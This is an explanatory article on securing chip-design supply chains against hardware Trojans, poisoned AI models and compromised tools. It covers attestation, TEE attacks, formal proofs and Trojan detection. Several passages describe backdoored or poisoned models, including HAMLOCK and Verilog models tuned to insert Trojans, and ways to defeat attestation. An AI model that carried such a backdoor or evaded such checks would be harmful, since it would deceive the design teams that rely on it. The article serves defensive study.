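The insider in the hotspot study could follow all these rules, since designers are supposed to contribute layouts and a second person would probably approve the poisoned clips. A record of who contributed each clip would help. The team could split its designers into two groups, train one detector on each group's clips and compare the results on new layouts. Only the detector trained on the insider's clips would mark hotspots as safe because of the cue, so the two would disagree on those clips. This doubles the training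 work, and each detector may be less accurate because it has half as much data. The method also fails if the insider has an accomplice in the other group.

### Standards and obligations

The US standards agency, NIST, publishes the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a set of practices that a company can add to its existing development process. NIST finalized version 1.1 in February 2022. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) drafted version 1.2 in December 2025, and NIST took comments on it until 30 January 2026.

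A companion document, the AI profile, was finalised in July 2024. It adds practices specific to AI models, according to NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page. Its recommendations include protecting training data from unauthorised changes and checking it for signs of poisoning before use.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and foreign partners published *AI Data Security*, which covers poisoned data, other weaknesses in the data supply chain and gradual changes in data. Its ten steps include tracking where data came from, signing each revision and restricting access, all of which a design house could apply to its own layouts and RTL. That September, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, approved *Signing ML Artifacts*, which describes how to build tamper-proof records about models.

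All of these documents are voluntary. NIST recommends its framework, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says only that organisations are "encouraged" to review the data guidance. From 2022, however, the White House required federal agencies to obtain a statement from each software supplier that it followed NIST's practices. It dropped that requirement in January 2026 and left the decision to each agency. A chip company can still write any of these documents into a contract.

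The contract should ask for evidence of compliance, because NIST doesn't certify companies against its framework and a customer has little way to test an EDA vendor's statement that it complies. From level 2, SLSA requires a signed record of how the software was built, which the customer's own software can check. A vendor could ship one with every release and plug-in. It can name the version it built and the service that built it without revealing its source code.

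### Encrypted circuit blocks

Licensed circuit blocks often arrive encrypted under IEEE 1735, the industry standard that Chhotaray and colleagues criticised in 2017. The vendor encrypts the RTL with a random session key, then encrypts that key separately for each design tool that may open the block, using the toolmaker's public key. The tool contains the matching private key, so it can recover the session key and decrypt the block.

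In *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021), Speith, Schweins and colleagues extracted those private keys from tools made by Intel, Xilinx, Cadence, Siemens, Microsemi and Lattice. Intel's and Cadence's took about an hour each, and Xilinx's, the hardest, took two weeks. A master's student and a doctoral student did most of the work, with help from an experienced cryptographer. Three of the six companies had no real protection for their keys. All six acknowledged the findings and had fixed the problem or were working on it when the paper came out.

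The standard recommends using the same key in every copy of a tool, so anyone who extracts it once can decrypt every block encrypted for that tool. Because most blocks support several tools, an attacker needs the key from only the least secure one. With the keys, the researchers could decrypt a block, change it and encrypt it again. A tool would accept the altered block because the standard protects the integrity of the attached licence terms but not of the block itself.

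Chhotaray and colleagues recommended better cryptography. Speith and colleagues argue that this can't be enough, because the design tool runs on the customer's computer and has to hold the readable RTL in memory while it works. Running the whole tool inside protected hardware would hide the memory but slow the tool down, and the finished layout would still contain enough information to reconstruct the block. When the 2017 flaws came out, the IEEE asked companies to secure their supply chains and rely on licence agreements. It had still not changed the standard when Speith and colleagues wrote their paper.

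The standard is designed to stop buyers from stealing a block, and it gives a buyer worried about Trojans no way to confirm who made it. Tom Shrimpton, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, told FICS Research, a cybersecurity institute at the University of Florida, that an affected customer "would have no way of knowing" about a malicious change. Encryption also prevents reviewers from running their own Trojan detector on the RTL, and can hide a malicious input file. One accidental benefit is that an AI agent can't read instructions planted in encrypted comments.

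Speith and colleagues suggest that vendors sign the encrypted file containing a design block, or that buyer and vendor compare its hash by hand on machines with no network connection. Either would detect changes made in transit. Neither would detect a Trojan inserted by the vendor, or changes made by a corrupted design tool after the check. To find those, the buyer has to be able to read the design. Speith and colleagues point out that many blocks implement well-known interfaces or algorithms and so contain few secrets worth protecting, and that military or critical systems may require inspection. A buyer could reasonably insist on readable RTL for any block that handles encryption keys or can reach main memory, and accept encryption for the rest.

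### Proving the tools correct

A signature on a design tool doesn't rule out bugs in it. Formal proof can, for a precisely stated kind of bug. CompCert, a compiler for the language C, has been the model since 2005, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Its developers proved that the programs it produces behave as their source code requires, and a computer checked the proof. The equivalent statement for a synthesis tool would be

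for every RTL design r and netlist n, if synth(r) = n, then n behaves as r does

A tool with such a proof could not turn valid RTL into the wrong circuit, which the tools that Solt and Razavi tested sometimes did. Proofs like this have taken a lot of work. CompCert's proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself, according to Dafny (2025), a project that makes a language for proved programs. Researchers have built proved tools for hardware, including Vericert, which converts C to Verilog, and Lutsig, which synthesises Verilog. Both are prototypes and optimise far less than commercial tools.

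AI has made it much easier to prove properties of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) reported that its model Claude, working with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, and Anthropic turned each test into a mathematical claim that the compiled program would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the proof system Rocq, a small program that checks every step, confirmed them. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET (2026) adds that Claude found and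 fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

Mavurapu and colleagues also found memory errors in open-source design tools. The parts of a tool that read Verilog, cell libraries and compressed files look like good candidates for the same treatment, since they resemble the libraries Claude worked on. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a common compression library, follows its published format. This is a stronger result than showing that the code doesn't crash, because it concerns what the code outputs.

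Writing such proofs for a whole design tool would take more work. OpenNET reports that a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. At that rate, a tool with five million instructions would need about 170 million lines, nearly as many as the 180 million in the entire project. The proofs also assume that the program does one thing at a time on a simplified model of a RISC-V computer, while commercial design tools run on many processor cores at once.

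A proof about one compiled file applies only to that file, so a team still needs the file's hash to confirm that it is running the version the proof covers. Hashmat and colleagues' malicious libraries would have bypassed any proof by replacing the proved library.

Checking tools can have bugs too, so they also need to be checked. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean, a system similar to Rocq, has several versions of its kernel in different programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. A design team that uses equivalence checkers from two vendors relies on the same principle.

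Someone also has to write down what the program should do, as Metz notes in *Cyber Defence*. This made a difference in Anthropic's bug-finding tests, which also turned up the Caliptra flaw. Researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 code containing 21 known bugs and had it look for them by writing informal correctness proofs, and it found eight. When they also stated the rule each piece of code was supposed to follow, it found all 21.

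Chip design tools must follow the meaning of Verilog, which is complicated enough that established tools disagree about it. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, chipmakers including Nvidia are testing Aristotle, a proof-writing agent from the company Harmonic that supports Verilog. In the same article, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that letting AI write the specifications can give developers a false sense of security.

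The choice of rule matters even more when the bug is deliberate. A synthesis tool built to plant Trojans could run for years without a crash, so it could pass a proof of the kind Anthropic published for the 123 libraries. It would fail only a proof that the netlist always matches the RTL, and no commercial synthesis tool is known to have such a proof. An equivalence check gives a design team the same assurance for one netlist at a time.

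## Protected hardware for design computers and AI models

A signature shows that a tool or model was genuine when someone checked it, but does not show whether the computer running it is secure. An intruder who controls that computer can alter the program in memory, copy the design or make the signature check report success. Several hardware features limit what such an intruder can do.

### What each measure guarantees

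A computer starts in stages. A small program loads a larger one, and so on until the operating system is running. With secure boot, each program checks the signature of the next and refuses to start it if the signature is wrong, so an intruder can't install an altered operating system that survives a restart. But a signed program with a known flaw still passes the check, and secure boot doesn't stop attacks on a machine that is already running.

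No earlier program can check the first program a computer runs at startup, so chipmakers put it in memory that nobody can rewrite, together with the key it uses to check the next program. This combination is called a hardware root of trust. Caliptra, the security block in which Anthropic's researchers found a flaw, provides one. A mistake in a root of trust undermines everything that starts after it.

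A hardware security module is a separate device that stores private keys and never releases them. A software vendor's build server sends it a hash of the software and gets back a signature. An intruder on that server can't copy the key and sign malware elsewhere, but can get signatures from the module for as long as the intrusion lasts. A module wouldn't have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the company itself signed the altered update.

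An isolated design network has no route to the internet. This makes a stolen design hard to send out, as an agent's isolated workspace does, but it also rules out externally hosted AI models. Designers still have to bring files in, and a malicious circuit block in those files works just as well on an isolated computer.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) encrypts a program's memory and blocks access from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and the people who run it. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, which developers usually have to rewrite to use it. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer. *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) describes this design as a response to the difficulty of programming for older TEEs such as SGX. Existing software runs unchanged,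 but the customer has to trust a complete operating system inside the protected area. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs also have a protected mode, and Cisco sells servers that combine these features with secure boot and several roots of trust.

### Remote attestation, step by step

When a design house runs a Verilog model on a rented server, its requests may contain secret RTL. The cloud company may promise to use a trusted execution environment (TEE), but the design house can't inspect the machine. Remote attestation gives the design house evidence from the hardware that the server is using a TEE.

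The evidence depends on a running hash called a measurement. The hardware starts with a fixed value M and updates it for each file f that it loads:

M_new = H(M_old ‖ H(f))

Software can add to the measurement but can't set it to a chosen value, so changing any file changes the result.

1. The design house prepares a virtual machine that contains an operating system, the software that runs the model and the hashes of the model's files. It works out the measurement it expects.
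2. The cloud company starts the virtual machine. The processor measures its contents, and the start-up software adds each model file before loading it.
3. The design house sends a random number n, which it has never used before.
4. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys and passes the public key p to the hardware. The hardware signs a report with a private key that should never leave the processor: Sign(M ‖ n ‖ H(p) ‖ v), where v is the version of the processor's firmware.
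5. The design house checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate. It then compares M with the expected measurement, confirms that n is its own number and rejects old firmware.
6. If the model runs on a GPU, the design house checks a separate report from the GPU.
7. The design house uses p to encrypt the key to its design files and sends the result. Only the virtual machine that made p can recover the key and open the files.

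If someone had swapped the model, M would be wrong at step 5 and the design house would withhold its key. The random number prevents the cloud company from presenting an old report as new.

Attestation proves which model is running, but it doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor. If a publisher trained the model on poisoned Verilog, the design house would calculate the expected measurement from the backdoored files, and the hardware would confirm a match. *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* (Dong, Feng and Wang, 2025) reports tests of three models that other researchers had tuned for hardware work on material that included the insertion of Trojans into RTL. Two of the models are called "poison_66", and the TEE ran them like any others.

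A customer of a hosted model doesn't have its weights, so it can't calculate M and has to accept a value from the provider or from an auditor who has seen the files. Attestation would then reveal a later switch of models, much as FlashProve's cryptographic proofs would. The proofs don't require trust in a chipmaker, but they need far more computing than a TEE, which usually adds less than 10% overhead.

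### Measured slowdowns

The best evidence on design tools comes from an IBM Research paper, *Enabling Performant and Secure EDA as a Service in Public Clouds* (Ye, Dunn and colleagues, 2024), which ran Siemens's Calibre on 1,736 processor cores in 28 AMD servers. The job was optical proximity correction, in which mask makers distort the shapes in a layout. Calibre cuts the layout into pieces, shares them among many workers and merges the results.

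| Set-up | Slowdown against the same servers without virtual machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machines | 4.98% |
| Protected virtual machines, with shared files opened outside them | 8.03% |
| Shared files opened inside the protected machines | 6.67% |
| The same, with encrypted files | 6.9% |
| The same, with encrypted files and network traffic | 7.13% |

Most of the slowdown comes from using virtual machines, which cloud customers often do anyway. Full protection took 2.05% longer than ordinary virtual machines, or about 12 minutes more on a ten-hour job. Opening the files inside the protected machine was both faster and safer because it removed a layer of sharing.

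Ye and colleagues say that, in their experience, if this tool runs in the cloud with little difficulty, most other digital design tools do too. However, they measured only this job, and its pieces are largely independent. Placement and routing might slow down more, because moving one cell affects many others.

The measurements for AI models on chip design work are harder to interpret. Dong and colleagues compared an Intel TDX machine with an unprotected server of the same kind and with an unprotected GPU.

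| Model | Tokens per second, GPU | Tokens per second, CPU | Tokens per second, CPU with TDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 203 | 10.3 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 117 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek tuned for hardware design, 7 billion | 165 | 2.0 | 7.5 |

Encrypting memory adds work, so it can't explain why two of these models ran faster with protection. The researchers attribute the speed-up to the way TDX configures the processor, but that doesn't explain why one model with 7 billion parameters was a quarter slower under TDX and another was almost four times as fast. The two set-ups probably used the processor's cores differently, in which case the figures are a poor measure of how much protection slows a model.

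The gap between processors and GPUs is clearer, with the GPU about 7 to 22 times as fast as TDX across the models tested. At the speeds in the last row, generating 1,000 tokens of Verilog takes six seconds on the GPU and more than two minutes under TDX. The delay would add up for an agent that rewrites code after every failed simulation.

Protected GPUs run language models almost as fast as unprotected ones. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that protection lowers throughput by 4% to 8% on Nvidia's H100, with a smaller loss for longer inputs and larger batches. On Intel processors, throughput fell by less than 10% and replies took up to 20% longer. *EnclaveX* (2026) attributes the GPU slowdown to extra copying between trusted and untrusted memory. Its own attestation software added no further delay when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ran on an H200. These tests used general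 language models, but models that write Verilog do the same kind of calculation.

### Attacks on memory encryption

Intel's original SGX for personal computers protected a small amount of memory with strong encryption. Server TEEs have to cover up to a terabyte, and their makers chose a faster method. A block of data P at memory address a becomes

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where E is encryption with a secret key and T is a number that depends on a. Nothing in the formula changes over time. Someone watching the memory can tell when the same data return to the same address, and someone who puts an old value of C back may get the processor to accept it as current.

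In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used the repeated values to steal an attestation key. In 2025 they built an interposer, which sits between a processor and its memory and records the traffic, from second-hand parts that cost less than $1,000. An earlier estimate for such equipment was $170,000. They also controlled the server's operating system. As Intel's attestation software signed a report, they matched the encrypted values the software read to values they had already identified. A single signature was enough to recover the key. The server had every update, and Intel's service rated it as trusted.

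With that key, they could sign a report for any computer. Step 5 of the procedure above would then succeed, and the design house would send the key to its files to an unprotected machine. Step 6 wouldn't help, because the researchers also passed off a GPU report from another computer as their own. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key without entering the cloud company's data centre, and use that key against any customer that accepts every genuine Intel processor, provided the attacker could also answer in the cloud company's place.

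Battering RAM, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, both reads and tampers with memory. According to KU Leuven, the interposer costs less than 50 euros, and a data-centre maintenance worker could install it. It works on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the DDR5 that TEE.fail attacks. The Hacker News (2025) explains that the device behaves normally during the start-up checks, then redirects protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes how the researchers replayed the measurement of a genuine virtual machine so that one with a backdoor passed attestation. A fresh random number does not prevent this, because the processor itself signs the wrong measurement.

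The chipmakers consider these attacks out of scope. Intel repeated its position on physical attacks in *TEE.fail* (2025) and told the researchers that an update couldn't change the encryption in existing processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no fix. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and was reportedly preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack.

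Bruce Schneier, a security expert, objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access. Chuang and colleagues partly blame the people who deploy the technology. They point out that Intel and AMD designed server TEEs for data centres whose operators guard the machines, but many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. A design house that rents a TEE to keep its files from a cloud company's administrators is protected against an administrator with only software access, but not against one who can also open the server.

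The vendors' partial remedies mostly concern where the machine is. Intel says that platform owners can use certificates to show which machines they control, and that an integrity mode on its newer Xeon processors gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues describe services that verify a machine's location and a stricter option, lists of individual processors in secure buildings. A design house could add such a list to step 5. A key stolen from an attacker's own server would then be useless, although an insider at the data centre could still steal one from a listed machine.

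In September 2026 researchers disclosed DDRop, another physical attack, in which a device that costs under $200 drops some writes to memory, so the processor keeps reading old data. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, it defeats Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, and the attacker needs control of the machine's software and only brief access to the machine itself.

### Flaws that firmware can fix

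Other attacks need no device. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, in *FABRICKED*, attacked AMD processors through the server motherboard's start-up firmware, which the cloud company controls. This firmware is supposed to lock the settings that route data around the processor, but a malicious version can skip that step and discard the data that should set up SEV-SNP's table of access rights. The processor then reports that protection is on when it isn't. The attack worked every time and could forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

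AMD fixed this flaw. *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, from AMD, lists firmware versions with release dates from November 2025 and the minimum security version for each affected server processor. The firmware version belongs in the attestation report because a design house that enforces the minimum at step 5 will then refuse a server whose owner hasn't installed the update.

The Hacker News lists three other attacks on AMD's technology from 2026. StackWarp, from January, lets a malicious host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine. Mior and Skyfall, from November, let a host read protected data, and Mior also lets it fake the signed report. AMD dated its first fixes for Mior and Skyfall 12 August but planned to give server makers the remaining firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior, so some servers are probably still exposed.

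Even a TEE without such flaws may leak information through side channels, such as a program's pattern of memory use. According to *TDXRay* (2026), most deployments are not designed to defend against side channels, and developers lack practical tools to measure the leakage. This leakage matters more for theft than for sabotage, since it lets an attacker learn about a design but not change it.

### HAMLOCK: half a backdoor in the model, half in the chip

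Attestation also assumes that the chip runs the model faithfully. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) divides a backdoor between an image-classification model and the chip that runs it.

1. The attacker alters the weights of one to three neurons, the units from which a network is built. A small square in the image, which is the input cue, now makes those neurons produce unusually high values.
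2. A hardware Trojan in the chip watches a few bits of those values. The high values are its Trojan trigger.
3. A second Trojan adds a large amount to the score for the answer the attacker wants.

On an uncorrupted chip, the altered models gave the attacker's answer for at most 0.6% of images with the cue. On a corrupted chip, they gave it for all such images when the attacker had altered one neuron, and for 93% to 100% when the attacker had altered three. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points.

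Neural Cleanse, which also failed on poisoned hotspot detectors, and a second scanner, MNTD, found none of the altered models. Both missed a conventional backdoor planted for comparison. Two more sensitive detectors, which examine individual images with full access to the model, easily caught the conventional backdoor but did no better than guessing on HAMLOCK. They look for signs that the cue leads the model to a wrong answer, but the HAMLOCK model answers correctly on its own. Retraining on images with the cue failed for the same reason.

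The evidence about the chip is more limited. In synthesis for a 45-nanometre process, the Trojans added at most 0.1% to the circuit's area. They increased power use by 3.4% in one compact design and by less than 0.1% in the other two. Amgain and colleagues call the Trojans undetectable, but they ran no hardware Trojan tests, which they judged impractical. The attacker must also control the chip's design or manufacture. The researchers considered custom accelerators for small devices and excluded commercial GPUs and processors.

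Attestation wouldn't expose this attack. If the victim downloaded an altered model, the expected measurement would describe the altered files, so the two would match. If the victim trained the model and a dishonest manufacturer changed it later, the hash should reveal the change, but the manufacturer's own chip would calculate the hash and could report a false value, which a software check can't rule out.

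One way to catch the Trojans is to run the same model on an unrelated chip and compare the answers. The answers should differ clearly when the cue appears, so the comparison has to continue while the system is in use, and checking every input doubles the computing. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, one of HAMLOCK's authors, suggested inspecting the finished silicon and monitoring the model's internal behaviour as it runs. He also expects the attack to carry over to language models on custom accelerators, and his group is working on that. If it does, a model that writes clean Verilog on its publisher's computers could write Trojans on a customer's.

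### Who protects the protecting chip

The processor that signs an attestation report comes from the same chain of potentially malicious suppliers, which *Towards Secure Composition of Integrated Circuits and Electronic Systems* (2020) also describes. A Trojan in the processor could sign a false measurement or open protected memory. Ruling that out would require checking the processor's design with tools that run on another processor, which could also contain a Trojan. AI adds to this circular dependence, since OpenAI's models helped to optimise Jalapeño, a chip built to run AI models.

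Timing makes it harder for a compromised processor to corrupt the design of later chips. A team designing a chip today uses processors whose layouts were finished some time ago. A Trojan in one of those processors would have to recognise tools and circuits that may not have existed when the attacker planted it in order to tamper with a particular new design. Thompson's compiler attack had a similar problem, but he could release a new version of the compiler.

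A general backdoor, like the one Samuel King's group built in 2008, requires no predictions because it gives the attacker control of the machine. But the attacker has to reach that machine to send the data that trigger the Trojan or to run a program there. An isolated design network makes this much harder, so it offers some protection against a corrupted processor as well as against ordinary intruders. An attacker could still hide the triggering data in a licensed block.

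A team can also repeat its most important checks on computers from different chipmakers, as in David Wheeler's test with two compilers. If the team runs the same files on an Intel machine and an AMD machine and compares the sign-off reports, a Trojan would have to falsify both reports in the same way to escape notice. The machines aren't fully independent, because both chipmakers may use the same design software and license blocks from the same firms. An older computer with a processor from another foundry would share fewer suppliers with them, and it could repeat a small check overnight even if it were too slow for daily work.

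Keeping the trusted part small also helps. Caliptra's source code is public, so outsiders can search it for mistakes, but nobody can tell from the source whether a foundry built the circuit it describes. Mathematical proofs depend less on any one chip. A corrupted processor might help produce a false result, but it would be unlikely to produce a valid proof of that result. A team can also run a small proof checker on several unrelated machines.

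## Checking the design independently of the tools

A team can examine the finished circuit whether or not it trusts the tools, models and suppliers that produced it. Most teams rely on simulation for this, but simulation can detect a hardware Trojan only if a test happens to activate its trigger.

### The odds of hitting a trigger

Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *VeriChat*, describe an AI assistant that answers questions about chip security and runs checks on RTL. They tried it on a Trojan that they had hidden in an S-box, a small substitution circuit inside AES. The Trojan waits for three particular bytes in a row, then leaks the encryption key through a status light. Three bytes are 24 bits, so random data match them with probability 2⁻²⁴, or about one in 17 million, in each clock cycle. The chance that N random cycles set off the Trojan is

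P = 1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁴)^N

P is about 6% for a million cycles, which take 17 minutes on a simulator that runs 1,000 cycles a second. Raising P to 99% takes about 21 hours on the same simulator.

The finished chip is much faster. At a billion cycles a second, random data would set off this Trojan about 60 times a second, so engineers might notice on the first day of bench testing. A careful attacker would therefore use a longer trigger.

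| Trigger length | Chance of hitting it in a million random cycles | Average wait on a chip running a billion cycles a second |
|---|---|---|
| 24 bits | 1 in 17 | 0.02 seconds |
| 32 bits | 1 in 4,300 | 4 seconds |
| 48 bits | 1 in 280 million | 3 days |
| 64 bits | 1 in 18 trillion | 585 years |

Even a 64-bit trigger could be too short for a popular product. If a million chips all processed random data, one of them would hit the trigger by chance about every five hours. A 128-bit trigger would solve this problem for the attacker and take roughly 20 more gates.

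A Trojan's payload should show up in the coverage report as code that the simulation never reached, but in a large design, a lot of harmless code for handling rare errors will show up there too.

### Following the secret through the circuit

A formal check can solve for the trigger instead of guessing it. *Towards Secure Composition of Integrated Circuits and Electronic Systems* lists one kind, information-flow tracking, among the defences that design software should support. An engineer marks a secret, such as an encryption key, and lists the places it must never reach. The software then gives every signal a one-bit label, which is 1 if the signal may depend on the secret.

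The labels follow the logic of the gates. An exclusive-or gate's output gets the label 1 if either input has it, because a change in one input always changes the output. An AND gate can block a secret, since its output is 0 whenever the other input is 0. Its rule therefore uses the values a and b as well as their labels:

L_out = (L_a AND b) OR (L_b AND a) OR (L_a AND L_b)

Suppose the status light in the S-box shows k AND t, where k is a key bit and t becomes 1 once the three bytes have arrived. The label of k is 1 and the label of t is 0, so the formula reduces to L_out = t. A model checker searches for any sequence of inputs that makes this label 1. It works back from t = 1 to the three bytes, and a 64-bit trigger is hardly more difficult than a 24-bit one. The engineer only needs to know that the key should not reach the status light, and doesn't have to suspect a Trojan.

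An engineer can also use the method in the other direction, by labeling everything an ordinary program can write and checking that none of it reaches the bit that grants full control of a processor. Such a check might have exposed the processor backdoor that Samuel King's group built in 2008.

Some secrets have to leave the block, though. The output of an AES circuit depends on the key by design, so the engineer must exempt it from the rule. The AES Trojan of Chhotaray and colleagues, which outputs the key for one particular input, would leak the key through this exempted output. To catch it, a team has to compare the block with a separately written AES circuit.

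A search of a limited number of cycles also misses a Trojan that activates later. Engineers can sometimes cover all future cycles with a proof by induction, which shows that the rule holds after a reset and that, if it holds in one cycle, it holds in the next. On a large design, the software may never finish, or may need extra facts that an engineer must work out by hand.

Information-flow rules for RTL also don't cover power consumption, and a synthesis tool can create a power leak without changing any output. *Towards Secure Composition* gives an example from a scheme that protects AES-like circuits against power measurements. The scheme splits a secret bit b into three random shares, with b = b₁ ⊕ b₂ ⊕ b₃, so that no single wire reveals it. To combine b with another protected bit a, the circuit needs the terms a₃b₁, a₃b₂ and a₃b₃ (adjacent letters mean AND), and it mixes in random bits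 before combining these terms.

Exclusive-or gives the same result in any order, so synthesis software may rearrange the sum to save time or space. If it adds the three terms first, one wire carries

a₃b₁ ⊕ a₃b₂ ⊕ a₃b₃ = a₃b

and the chip's power consumption can now reveal b. The equivalence check passes because the outputs haven't changed. An ordinary tool might do this by accident, and a corrupted one could do it on purpose and leave nothing that looks malicious.

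A team can look for such leaks after synthesis by simulating the netlist's power consumption for two sets of inputs. It then calculates Welch's t-statistic:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m is each set's average power, s² its variance and n the number of measurements. A value of t beyond about 4.5 in either direction is the usual sign that power depends on the data. The test's reliability depends on assumptions about noise, and it will miss a leak that stays off until a trigger arrives.

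### A second vendor or a second model

Every check is a program that someone could have corrupted. If one vendor's tool builds the circuit and another's checks it, an attacker has to corrupt both. The two tools may still share errors if they read the same cell library, as in the SynFuzz experiment.

A team with synthesis tools from two vendors can synthesise the same RTL with each and check that the two netlists are equivalent. This could expose the translation bugs that Solt and Razavi found, even those that a checker reading the RTL would share. Netlists are much simpler than RTL, so the checker is less likely to misinterpret them, and a bug would stay hidden only if both synthesis tools made the same mistake.

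Using several AI models as independent checks is harder to justify. Knechtel and colleagues describe NetlistWhisperer, in which several fine-tuned GPT models vote on which wires leak information. But the same review reports that the study VeriContaminated found nearly all of the VerilogEval benchmark in the training data of most commercial models. Models from rival companies have evidently been trained on much of the same Verilog, perhaps including the same poisoned files.

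If the team picks among the models' versions by majority vote in simulation, as in VRank, a version with a 64-bit trigger would match the clean ones and could win. An equivalence check between versions from two unrelated models would report the trigger as a mismatch. The check is practical for an adder or any other block whose specification fixes the output in every cycle. Two models asked for a memory controller will probably choose different timing, and the check would then report many harmless differences.

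### TPAD: hiding part of the design from the tools

*TPAD* (Wu, Ganesan and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to detect a Trojan's payload instead of its trigger. Checking circuits added to the chip predict a property of each output from the inputs and raise an alarm when the actual output doesn't match. Because the checks run throughout the chip's life, they can catch a Trojan that activates only after months.

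The predicted property is a set of check bits. Each one is the parity, or exclusive-or, of a randomly chosen group of output bits. If a Trojan flips many output bits at random, each check bit has an even chance of exposing the change, so r check bits catch it with probability

P = 1 − 0.5^r

Three check bits catch 87.5% of such changes and eight catch 99.6%.

An attacker who knew the groups could flip two bits that are always grouped together without changing the parity. Wu and colleagues therefore hide the groups behind small programmable switches, which the chip's owner sets after manufacture. They put at least 64 switches on the path to each check bit. An attacker who could guess each switch correctly 90% of the time would have only about a 0.1% chance (0.9⁶⁴) of getting all 64 right.

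Design software is a special problem for this scheme because it normally sees the whole circuit. A corrupted tool could make the same change to the main circuit and to the predictor, so that the two still agree. The researchers' answer is a split design flow, in which no run of a tool receives both parts:

1. A short script that the team trusts reads the RTL and writes separate RTL for the checking circuits.
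2. The synthesis software processes the original and the checking circuits in separate runs. It mustn't move any registers, since the two parts have to stay in step.
3. A second trusted script divides the chip's area into blocks.
4. The layout software places and wires each part while the other appears only as an empty box.
5. A third trusted script merges the two layouts into one file for the foundry.

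Wu and colleagues tried this on a data compressor, a processor and a signal-processing circuit. Splitting the flow added no area or delay, and all three layouts passed the LVS comparison with their netlists. But the checking circuits can add a lot of overhead.

| Circuit | Extra area | Extra power | Altered outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRISC processor, 3 check bits | 114% | 34% | 87.5% |
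| OpenRISC processor, 8 check bits | 157% | 60% | 99.6% |
| Data compressor | 27% | 9% | 99.998% |
| Signal-processing circuit (128-point Fourier transform) | 7.4% | 7% | 99% |

The last two need less extra circuitry because they use checks suited to the calculation. The compressor's checker decompresses the output and compares it with a stored copy of the input. A mathematical property of the Fourier transform lets a small circuit test a long calculation with one sum over the inputs and another over the outputs. A processor does too many different things for such a shortcut, and few companies would accept more than doubling its size. The scheme looks more realistic for a single sensitive block.

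A corrupted tool could also defeat the split by saving information about the main circuit and using it when it processes the checker, so the two runs should take place on separate machines or, better, with different vendors' tools. TPAD doesn't cover a Trojan that leaks data through power consumption or a hidden radio without changing any output.

Wu and colleagues assume that the RTL is clean, which is the biggest limitation of their approach for AI-written hardware. The trusted script derives the checker from the RTL, so if a backdoored language model has put a Trojan there, the checker will predict the same wrong answer that the Trojan produces.

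### AI models that search for Trojans

None of these methods gives a definite answer about Trojans in the RTL, so researchers have trained AI models to look for them. In the VeriChat demonstration, a user uploaded the S-box and asked for a security analysis. The assistant checked the syntax, then used Yosys to list the circuit's storage bits and found seven that an S-box doesn't need. It wrote a testbench that sent the three trigger bytes, and the simulation showed the key leaking over eight clock cycles. It then wrote formal rules and on the third attempt reported a proof that the status light could leak the key.

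Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* points out that the same team designed, planted and found this Trojan. It was also easy to recognise, since one of the seven surplus storage bits was named "trojan_armed". The simulation hit a one-in-17-million trigger because the language model had read the trigger bytes in the RTL. This is a sensible way to test a suspicion, but many vendors don't supply the readable code it requires. Counting storage bits also works better for an S-box, whose function is public, than for a vendor's own design.

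The formal proof is doubtful because the tool reported a violation at the first step of its search, while the Trojan needs three bytes in successive cycles to activate. The search probably began from an arbitrary state in which the Trojan was already active, and a harmless status light might have failed the check in the same way.

A human expert who reviewed VeriChat's answers to 40 other questions found that 87.73% of its factual claims were correct, more than 23 percentage points ahead of the next best system. About one claim in eight was still wrong. Saha and colleagues intend the assistant to support engineers rather than replace them.

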